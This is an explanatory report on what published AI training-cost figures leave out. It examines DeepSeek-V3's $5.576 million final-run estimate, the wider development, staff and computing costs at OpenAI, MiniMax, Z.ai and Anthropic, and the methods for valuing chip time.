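# What headline AI training costs leave out, and how they shaped claims about AI efficiency

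## What it costs to build a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies build these models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The cost given for a model depends on how much of the work before and after those calculations is counted.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its new model at $5.576 million in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek reportedly spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure from January to July 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 relayed these figures in *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) from the US news site The Information, which got them from unnamed sources.

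Both figures can be right. The $5.576 million is the cost, at an assumed rental price, of the chips used for the final training run, which produces the released version of a model. It excludes the experiments that came before. DeepSeek spent the 11 billion yuan on rented servers, chips and other equipment for all its work while the company was growing fast, and some of that equipment will still be running years from now.

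DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that was early to use AI in its trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 AI chips in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. High-Flyer funded the new company alone because outside investors saw no business model in it, and in early 2025 the two still often shared staff and computers. DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan, according to a regulatory filing cited in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The DeepSeek models most relevant here are V3 and R1. V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose model for conversation, writing and programming. R1, released in January 2025, builds on V3 and works through a problem at length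 in writing before it answers. R1 made DeepSeek famous, along with the cost figure for V3.

The A100 and its faster successor, the H100, are processors that the US company Nvidia makes for AI work. The H800 and H20 are variants of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower connections between chips, and the H20 has much less computing power. US rules limit which of these processors Nvidia may sell to China. In November 2026, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government was also moving to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia hardware abroad.

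### From first experiments to daily use

Engineers building a language model first test ideas on a small model that trains quickly, then try the ones that help on a larger model. This work takes chips and a great deal of staff time. For example, one of DeepSeek's best-known techniques, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, so that the model needs less memory while generating more. Patel and colleagues report that developing it took a team several months and used chips along the way. Many of the experiments are ablations, which change or remove one part of a design to see what that part contributes. An engineer might train the same small model twice, once to predict only the next word and once to predict several words ahead, and compare the scores.

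Other staff meanwhile prepare the data. They collect text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much programming code, mathematics or Chinese to include. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the expense at this stage is salaries and payments for data, such as the fee to license an archive. The company also uses chips at this stage if it has an existing model write some of the training text, called synthetic data.

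Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model goes through that whole body of text. At each step it predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions slightly. Nearly all the cost of this phase is chip time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that saves a great deal of computation by using only some of the parameters (37 billion in V3) for each token. Pre-training still occupied 2,048 H800 chips for most of two months. In two shorter phases that followed, DeepSeek trained the model to handle documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

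A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training tunes it to follow instructions, reason and behave appropriately. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward the better attempts. This phase requires chips, staff and bought data, since companies often pay specialists to write or grade answers. Companies can get good answers more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek's V3 learned part of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, which DeepSeek evidently had working in-house before it released either V3 or R1.

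Releasing a model is cheap by comparison. Staff test it, which takes some chip time, and then either open a paid service or, as DeepSeek did with V3, put the model's files online for anyone to download. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, then begins and continues for as long as people use the model. Every question uses chip time, so the bill rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. 黄 (2026) writes in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article on DeepSeek's plans for a stock-market listing, that the company's computing costs used to come mostly before a release, but now every call to the model adds to them too.

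### Measuring the computing

Most of these chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, originally designed for video games but also suited to the arithmetic of AI. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips running for a full day add up to 49,152 GPU-hours.

GPU-hours measure how long chips run, but a fast chip does more computation in an hour than a slow one. Researchers therefore compare the size of training runs on different hardware by counting FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. An H800 can perform up to 989 trillion of these operations per second in a number format common in training.

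No real run keeps up that pace, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves, so an H800 that averages 247 trillion operations per second has a utilisation of 25%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, and less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts.

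With these quantities one can turn the size of a run into money, and Denain and Wu do it with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The division gives the number of GPU-hours, with 3,600 converting seconds to hours. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) on H800s at 25% utilisation needs about 2.2 million GPU-hours, which cost about $4.5 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu treat rents from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour as plausible, along with the spread in utilisation, so the same run could cost anywhere from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. An outsider who knows only the size of a run can therefore misjudge its cost by a wide margin. For V3, DeepSeek knew its own GPU-hours and had to assume only the rental price.

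### Four places to draw the line

Even when the price of computing is settled, a cost estimate depends on which computing and which other expenses it includes. There are four common scopes, each including everything in the one before.

1. The final run. This covers the chip time for pre-training and post-training of the released model and nothing else. DeepSeek stopped here, and wrote that its total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".
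2. All development compute. This adds the experiments, the synthetic data and the models that the company trained but never released. The difference can be large: Denain and Wu put OpenAI's development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which final runs took roughly a tenth.
3. Development compute plus staff and data. Salaries come in here, as do licence fees and payments to the people who write and grade answers. For most products this is roughly what "the cost of developing it" would mean.
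4. The company's whole spending. This takes in inference, hardware bought for future work, and the ordinary expenses of a business.

Only the final training run clearly belongs to one model. A failed experiment may help engineers avoid a mistake in every later model, and there is no obvious way to divide its cost among them. Estimates of development compute therefore usually cover a whole company over a period, and the analyst has to decide which models belong to that period. Denain and Wu compare a year of spending with the final runs of models released in a year that starts one quarter later, reasoning that companies spend the money some months before they release the model. This convention is sensible, though a different lag would give a somewhat different ratio.

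A dollar spent on experiments also tends to buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, so experiments' share of spending can overstate their share of computation. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and engineers stop to find out why.

Even when an estimate covers a whole company's spending, it can be hard to tell which costs belong to that company. Patel and colleagues describe a pool of chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek share for trading, research, training and inference. Neither firm has published the records needed to work out how much of the pool's cost should count as an AI cost.

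None of the four figures is the true cost for every purpose. The final run is the right one for comparing the efficiency of two training methods, because the failures along the way have little bearing on how well the finished method works. But a newcomer deciding how much money to raise needs to count more than the final run. Patel and colleagues object to the V3 figure for this reason, and compare it to quoting one item on a product's parts list as the price of the whole product. However, Denain and Wu observe that if most development spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who can learn the answers from the leaders might match their results for a fraction of the original cost. The cost of the final run is still too low an estimate of what that competitor would spend, but it may be closer than the leader's full development bill.

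### Rent, amortised cost and purchase price

Whichever chips a cost estimate includes, there are three usual ways to value them. The rental-price method multiplies GPU-hours by a market rent, whoever owns the chips. The amortised-cost method charges the run part of each machine's purchase price, in proportion to the share of the machine's working life that the run uses. The third method counts the full purchase price of the machines.

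A hypothetical example shows how much the answers differ. A company pays $40 million for 1,000 chips and their servers, expects them to last four years, and uses them all for two months on a single training run.

| Method | Calculation | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price | 1.46 million GPU-hours at $2 | $2.9 million |
| Amortised cost | 2 of 48 months of a $40 million purchase | $1.7 million |
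| Purchase price | all 1,000 chips and their servers | $40 million |

The rent is higher than the amortised cost here because it also has to cover electricity, the building, repairs, weeks when nobody hires the machines, and the provider's profit. An owner pays for most of those things too, so a careful amortised figure includes them. That figure also depends on a guess about how long the chips will stay useful. If the company above replaces its chips after three years, the amortised cost of the same run rises from $1.7 million to $2.2 million.

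Using the rental price treats companies that own their chips the same as those that rent them, which makes it easier to compare runs at different companies. It doesn't show whether a company could have obtained the chips. The purchase price is relevant to that question, since a company that cannot rent must find the $40 million before it trains anything. However, the purchase price is far too high as the cost of one run, because the machines can be used for another 46 months.

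In principle, any of the three valuation methods can be used with any of the four boundaries, but company accounts do not always keep the two choices separate. The Chinese developer Z.ai disclosed its development compute costs when it went public, and Denain and Wu note that the figure consists of fees to outside computing providers. Z.ai also owns some equipment, and the total omits the cost of any research done on it. A rival that did the same work entirely on rented machines would appear to have spent more.

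DeepSeek used the narrowest boundary and the rental-price method. According to Patel and colleagues, it runs most of its own data centres, so the $2 an hour behind its total was an assumed rental price rather than one it paid.

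## How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2,788,000 GPU-hours over three training stages and prices each hour at the assumed $2. The table shows that calculation and the cost of the same hours at $1.50 and $3, the lowest and highest rents that Denain and Wu treat as plausible.

| Stage | GPU-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 (DeepSeek's figure) | At $3 an hour |
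|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $3.996 million | $5.328 million | $7.992 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.179 million | $0.238 million | $0.357 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.008 million | $0.010 million | $0.015 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $4.182 million | $5.576 million | $8.364 million |

The total depends far more on which costs DeepSeek counted than on the rental price it assumed. Each ten-cent change in the hourly rent moves the total by about $280,000, which matters in a careful comparison. But no plausible rent changes the order of magnitude, since the same hours would cost $100 million only at about $36 an hour.

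Pre-training makes up almost 96% of the total. DeepSeek put its speed at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2,664,000 GPU-hours, exactly the figure DeepSeek reported, so it probably calculated the hours from a steady speed instead of adding up a log of chip use. If so, the total leaves out any time the chips stood idle after a fault. That time may have been small, since DeepSeek reports that training was stable and that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state.

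DeepSeek's published settings imply that context extension, the training on long documents, used about 126 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the number used in pre-training, but each token took about five times as many GPU-hours as a pre-training token. The extra time went to attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, because tokens late in a long document have many more predecessors than tokens in a short passage.

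In the introduction, DeepSeek states immediately after the total that it covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3". The abstract omits this caveat and gives 2.788 million GPU-hours as what V3 needed "for its full training", which readers could easily take to mean everything. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists what sceptics found missing: salaries, the purchase and labelling of data, failed runs and other research costs. DeepSeek's caveat does not mention salaries or data purchases, but the total cannot include them because it was calculated only from chip hours and a rental price.

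### Are the hours plausible?

An outsider can test the hours against the size of the run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For V3's pre-training the rule gives:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

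The 2,664,000 GPU-hours equal about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. That is roughly 35% of the H800's peak of 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers. V3 did most of its heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the chips averaged only about 17% of that peak. Both figures are plausible, though the first is at the top of Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35% and would mean DeepSeek ran its chips well.

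The test can rule out a reported figure that is far too low. Even at the chips' full 16-bit peak, the run would have needed over 900,000 hours, so a claim of 200,000 would have been absurd. An outsider cannot use the test to prove that DeepSeek used no more hours than it reported. But if the chips had managed only 15% of their 16-bit peak, pre-training would have taken about 6.2 million hours and cost about $12 million at $2 an hour. Poor efficiency alone could therefore have roughly doubled the cost, but not raised it to hundreds of millions.

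The result also depends on V3's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but DeepSeek is the only source for the token count. Training on twice as many tokens would have taken about twice as long.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek staff, compared V3's training speed under two ways of wiring the chips together. With the wiring DeepSeek had used for V3, 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or about 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the reported figure.

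They also put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token. The rule of thumb gives 222 billion, mainly because it leaves out the computation used to compare tokens in attention. With the higher count, the speed comes to 386 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the 16-bit peak, close to the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured. These numbers all come from DeepSeek, so they show that its account is consistent across two papers and several separate quantities, but not that it is true.

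*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) checks DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure from outside the company. Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, applied general formulas for the computation needed to train a language model to V3's published dimensions. The formulas gave 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and Press called the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million "remarkably good".

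The close match between Press's estimate and DeepSeek's figure is partly luck. Press assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, which made the estimate too high because DeepSeek used about 4,000. Press also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, where most researchers count two, and this made the estimate too low. With both choices changed, the formulas give about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, in line with the count by Zhao and colleagues. At Press's assumed speed of 300 trillion operations per second, that would take about 3.4 million hours. The estimate was a little below DeepSeek's figure and is now nearly a quarter above it, which is still good agreement for formulas this general.

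Press estimates that the run cost $2.9 million, much less than DeepSeek's figure, mostly because Press assumes a lower price per chip. That price is $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour, and mainly covers the hardware. Press adds that full operating costs could be 50% to 100% higher, which would raise the price to between about $1.70 and $2.30 an hour, so DeepSeek's assumption of $2 looks reasonable.

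### How the design cut the hours

A training run needs fewer GPU-hours if the model requires fewer operations, if the chips perform each operation faster, or if the chips spend less time idle. V3 had a design choice aimed at each of these.

A design called mixture of experts reduced the number of operations. Of V3's 61 layers, 58 each have most of their parameters in 256 small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores all 256 and sends the token to the eight that score highest. One more expert processes every token. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken about 18 times as many operations in training.

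That ratio exaggerates the saving, because a model that uses all its parameters for every token can reach the same quality with fewer of them. Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model that uses all of its 72 billion parameters this way, is a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues put a model of its size at 394 billion operations per token, against V3's 250 billion, and V3 scored better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. If such a model had trained on as many tokens as V3 and run as many operations per GPU-hour, it would have needed about 4.2 million GPU-hours. V3's design also lets the total number of parameters grow faster than the computation per token. V3 has nearly three times as many parameters as DeepSeek's previous model, V2, but needs only about 1.6 times as many operations per token.

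The saving depends on the router spreading the work evenly. If it keeps selecting the same few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others sit idle. Engineers usually prevent this by penalising uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router selects. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

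Calculating with 8-bit numbers made each operation faster, because the H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, so it is much less precise, and rounding errors can become a problem. To fit numbers into the narrow 8-bit range, the program scales them by the largest one, so a single extreme value can push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It also moved running sums into a more precise format at short intervals, and kept 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for sensitive parts such as attention and the router.

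DeepSeek tested this method on two smaller models, training each once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit arithmetic. For each model, the prediction error of the two versions differed by less than 0.25%. The larger model had about 230 billion parameters and was trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens each time. Its two runs together took around 7% as much computation as V3's whole pre-training, but the $5.576 million excludes them because they were experiments.

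DeepSeek did not publish a 16-bit running time for V3, so it is hard to say how many hours the 8-bit format saved. The saving must have been less than half, because the format doubles speed only in theory. According to *Memory*, a technical analysis of training V3 on this generation of chips, handling all the scaling factors uses up part of that gain, and converting numbers to 8 bits also takes time.

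The 8-bit format also saved memory, since its numbers take up half the space of 16-bit ones. *Memory* calculates that a naive set-up would need more than 100 times the memory of one chip. By saving memory in several ways, DeepSeek avoided splitting individual calculations between chips, which would have put heavy traffic on the H800's slow connections.

Those connections were also why DeepSeek overlapped communication with computation. It spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to its experts and back. The company found that this traffic took about as long as the computation. If the chips had done the two in turn, training would have taken roughly twice as long.

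DeepSeek's solution was a scheduling method called DualPipe. Each chip works on two small batches of text at once, running one forward through the model to make predictions and the other backward to adjust the parameters. While the chip calculates for one batch, the network carries data for the other. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this communication. The company also limited the router to sending each token to at most four servers, so the token's data crosses the slower network between servers no more than four times. Faster links inside each server then carry it to the right chips. Zhao and colleagues timed a training step at 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent about 2.1 seconds waiting for their turn in the schedule.

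Multi-head latent attention did little to lower the $5.576 million, because it saves memory mainly when the finished model runs. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes for each token of earlier text, compared with about 328 for Qwen2.5 72B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Qwen about 33, so the same chips can serve more users at a time with V3. This lowers the cost of inference, which DeepSeek's figure doesn't include.

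### The 5,000 hours of post-training

Post-training accounts for $10,000 of the total, or 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would finish that in about two and a half hours, which seems very little for a whole stage of training.

The 5,000 GPU hours DeepSeek counted for post-training are enough for some of the work. DeepSeek first tuned V3 on 1.5 million example answers, going through the set twice. At the speed of pre-training, 5,000 hours would cover about 28 billion tokens, or about 9,000 per example on each pass. Most answers are far shorter than that, so there would have been time left for reinforcement learning, although chips work less efficiently in that phase.

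Producing the examples took much more work. For mathematics, programming and logic, DeepSeek had an internal R1 model write solutions, which were accurate but often too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained separate models for particular subjects, using hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, to write answers that kept R1's self-checking but were more concise. It then selected examples for V3 from those answers. For creative writing and simple questions, an older model, V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

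DeepSeek does not say how much of this the 5,000 hours include. The total covers only the official training of V3, so it most likely leaves out the training of R1 and the subject models, and probably also the computing used to generate their answers. It certainly leaves out the annotators' pay.

The omission matters because V3 got much of its reasoning ability by learning from a reasoning model. When DeepSeek tried this method on V2.5, the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its score on a programming test rose from 31.1% to 37.4%. A developer with V3's design and training text but no reasoning model to learn from would have had to do without those gains or build one, which would have cost far more than the $10,000.

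### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek later gave a separate figure for R1, but it did not feature training cost prominently in the paper on its next major model, V4. The V3 paper gave the GPU-hours in its abstract and the cost in dollars in its introduction. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists no section on training cost, and the abstract and introduction contain neither figure. Their efficiency figures are for running the model. With a text of one million tokens, for example, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the operations per token that the earlier V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for its record of the text.

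DeepSeek published enough about V4-Pro for a rough estimate of its pre-training cost. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as many as for V3. If the chips ran as fast as they did for V3, pre-training took about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $15.7 million at $2 an hour. A smaller version, V4-Flash, would add about $4 million. These estimates could be well off, because V4 handles attention differently and DeepSeek may have trained it on other chips or at another speed.

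They also leave out post-training, an omission that would matter more for V4. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, and used reinforcement learning to improve each one. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. A count limited to the released model, like the 5,000 hours for V3, would include that last step but not the specialists' training.

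## Experiments, failed runs and staff

Before a company commits thousands of chips to one run for weeks, its engineers have to choose the model's size, design and training text. They settle most of those questions by training other models. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure excludes the cost of that computing.

### What comes before a final run

Engineers use scaling experiments to predict how a design will work in a large model. They train a series of small models, each with several times as much computation as the one before, and record how well each predicts text. The prediction error usually falls along a smooth curve, which they can extend to estimate a much larger model's error. To compare two designs, they train a series for each, because some improvements that look large in a small model shrink or disappear in bigger ones.

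Individual ablations are cheap, but engineers run many of them. An experiment with 1% of the computation of V3's pre-training would cost about $53,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, so a hundred of them would cost as much as the pre-training. Promising ideas then need a larger test. DeepSeek's larger comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would have cost roughly $370,000 at the same rent.

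Generating synthetic data also takes computing. Generating a token needs about a third as many operations as training on one, because the model makes a prediction without updating its parameters. However, chips run less efficiently when they generate text, which can cancel out the difference. Developers also discard many of the generated answers, which take as much computing to produce as the ones they keep.

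Some large training runs fail, for example because the prediction error jumps and doesn't recover, or because the finished model is no better than a cheaper one. Other runs produce models that are useful but never released, such as the subject-specific models that DeepSeek trained to write examples for V3. A run can also fall short of its goal and still produce a model the company can release. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

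Without the experiments, engineers would have to guess. The final run would be the first test of every choice at once, and if the model turned out badly, nobody would know which choice had caused it. Each repeat of V3's run to find out would cost another $5 million, compared with $53,000 for a small test. A company can avoid some of this work by copying published methods, but it still has to check that they suit its own data and chips.

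Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but took more computing to develop. From late 2024, new post-training methods let companies get much more out of a given amount of pre-training. In Epoch's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. But OpenAI needed many experiments to make the new methods work, and such experiments cost more on larger models. OpenAI's spending on development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

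### The share that goes to final runs

Companies rarely publish what they spend on development compute, but two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the disclosed amounts with the estimated cost of each company's final training runs, and added Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Spending period | Models counted | Development compute | Share for final runs |
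|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares imply that final runs cost about $480 million at OpenAI, $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on development as either of the others, but all three companies spent more than three-quarters of the money on things other than final runs.

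The spending of the two Chinese companies comes directly from their accounts, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. They took the number of operations for each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars with their cost formula, assuming H800 chips. For MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained with 8-bit numbers, they used a peak speed of 1,513 trillion operations per second instead of 989 trillion. Where a company had released both a base model and a tuned version, they counted the pre-training once.

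Because nobody outside the companies knows the utilisation or the rent, Denain and Wu ran a simulation that calculated the total 50,000 times, each time drawing both at random from plausible values. In four-fifths of the draws, utilisation in pre-training fell between 15% and 35%, and rent between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. For models whose developers had published too little, they also drew the number of operations at random. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

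In each round, the program used the same utilisation and rent for every model. Denain and Wu reasoned that both depend mostly on market conditions and the period, so an estimate that is too low for one model is probably too low for the others. Drawing them separately for each model would have cancelled out many of the errors and made the totals look more certain than they are.

Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the lower range, the same number of operations would cost about three times as much. This could make a large difference for a reasoning model, though it makes little for a model with brief reinforcement learning.

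### How reliable the percentages are

The sample is only three companies, included because figures were available for them. The estimate for MiniMax also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax published so little about the model's training that Denain and Wu put its cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle value of $18 million. At $51 million, Hailuo 02 alone would account for 36% of MiniMax's development compute, and all final runs together would account for nearly half.

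Without the Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares, though the 90% range is still wide, from 6.4% to 23.5%. This calculation understates the share because it removes the video models' final runs but keeps the research that went into them. Denain and Wu think their middle value for Hailuo 02 is reasonable, because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn the most.

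Z.ai's 12.3% share for final runs, by contrast, is probably too high, because the total leaves out research on the company's own machines.

The figure for OpenAI comes from documents the company gave investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter. According to Epoch AI, press reports based on them put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion on development in all. If the cost was spread over four years, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would make up about 7% of it. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%.

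The cost of OpenAI's final runs is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, since all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even the highest figure is only about a quarter of the $5 billion in development compute, and OpenAI's final runs would need to have cost more than five times the estimate to make up half of that total.

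These percentages are all shares of spending, and final runs probably take a larger share of the operations. If experiments and other research achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. The true difference in utilisation is unknown, so OpenAI's 9.6% figure can't be used to work out how much of its computation went into research.

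It is therefore fairly certain that final runs took less than half of development spending at OpenAI and Z.ai, and likely that they did at MiniMax. The exact percentages and the reasons they differ are much less certain.

### The same shares applied to V3

If V3's final run had been between 9.6% and 22.6% of the related development compute, that compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million, including the final run itself:

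$5.576 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $25 million

$5.576 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $58 million

This calculation illustrates scale and is not an estimate of what DeepSeek spent. The percentages come from three other companies and differ by more than a factor of two. DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments than OpenAI because it could learn from others, or more because V3's design was unusual. The wider range for MiniMax without its video models, 6.4% to 23.5%, would give $24 million to $87 million.

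The percentages also cover everything a company trained over a year. DeepSeek was developing other models at the same time, including R1, so applying a company-wide ratio to V3 assumes that V3 needed an average amount of research for its size. A better estimate would require DeepSeek's own records of chip use, which it has not published.

### Salaries and other costs

Companies also pay for staff and other expenses on top of computing. Epoch AI used the listing documents to break down all of MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending, and relied on press reports for Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, has since provided better figures. Anthropic warns on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed", but a company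 can face legal liability for false statements in such a filing, so the figures are more trustworthy than leaked forecasts.

The Anthropic totals below come from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), which relays what Reuters saw in a draft of the prospectus. The other figures are Epoch AI's, including its estimate of Anthropic's development compute, which is based on press reports.

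| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $12,650 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| All computing | $7,330 million (58%) | $180 million (57%) | $192 million (62%) |
| Development compute | about $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Staff and everything else | $5,320 million (42%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
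| Staff alone | no separate figure | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |

Computing made up a similar share of spending at all three companies, although Anthropic's budget was about 40 times as large and covered a longer period. For every dollar of development compute, MiniMax spent about 34 cents on staff and Z.ai about 39 cents. Those amounts cover all employees, including sales and administration, so research staff alone cost less. At the same rates, staff would add a little over a third to the illustrative figures for V3.

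Anthropic's filing shows how wrong press estimates can be. Epoch AI had estimated that the company spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, which was only about 7% too low. But it had estimated staff and other costs at $2.9 billion, when they were actually $5.3 billion. Epoch AI had worked backwards from a forecast loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often also exclude share-based pay from this measure, which might explain part of the gap.

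EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its total operating costs were about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 53%.

It is harder to work out how much of that computing went to development. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and describes a further $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for research and development. But $9.7 billion is more than Anthropic's entire computing expense, so at least $750 million of it must have gone on something else, most likely staff. If the $2.4 billion for customers was all computing,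 no more than about $6.5 billion was left for development, and at least $3.2 billion of the research budget went on salaries, share-based pay and other costs.

Share-based pay is easy to overlook because a company pays no cash when it grants the shares. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the half-year, excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash charges. Those charges therefore came to about $2.3 billion, and share-based pay was probably a large part of them. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million. Anthropic's revenue in the year to June 2026 was nearly $20 billion, which implies a fairly small workforce of about 3,000, or more if the per-employee figure is based on later, higher revenue.

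None of these figures separates Anthropic's final runs from its experiments, so they cannot be added as a fourth case to Denain and Wu's comparison. They do show that matching a model to the wrong quarter can change the result a great deal, because spending on computing grew by two-thirds between the first and second quarters of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts it at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

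The same problem affects Denain and Wu's figures for the Chinese companies. Of the $216 million they count for Z.ai over twelve months, $183 million falls in the last six, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. If Denain and Wu had assumed a longer delay between spending and release, they would have compared Z.ai's models with a period of much lower spending, and the share for final runs would have been higher. The two sources disagree slightly on MiniMax. Epoch AI's breakdown shows $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu count $141 million for twelve months that include those nine. MiniMax presumably spent something in the other three months, so its true share for final runs may be somewhat below 22.6%.

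### Dividing research among models

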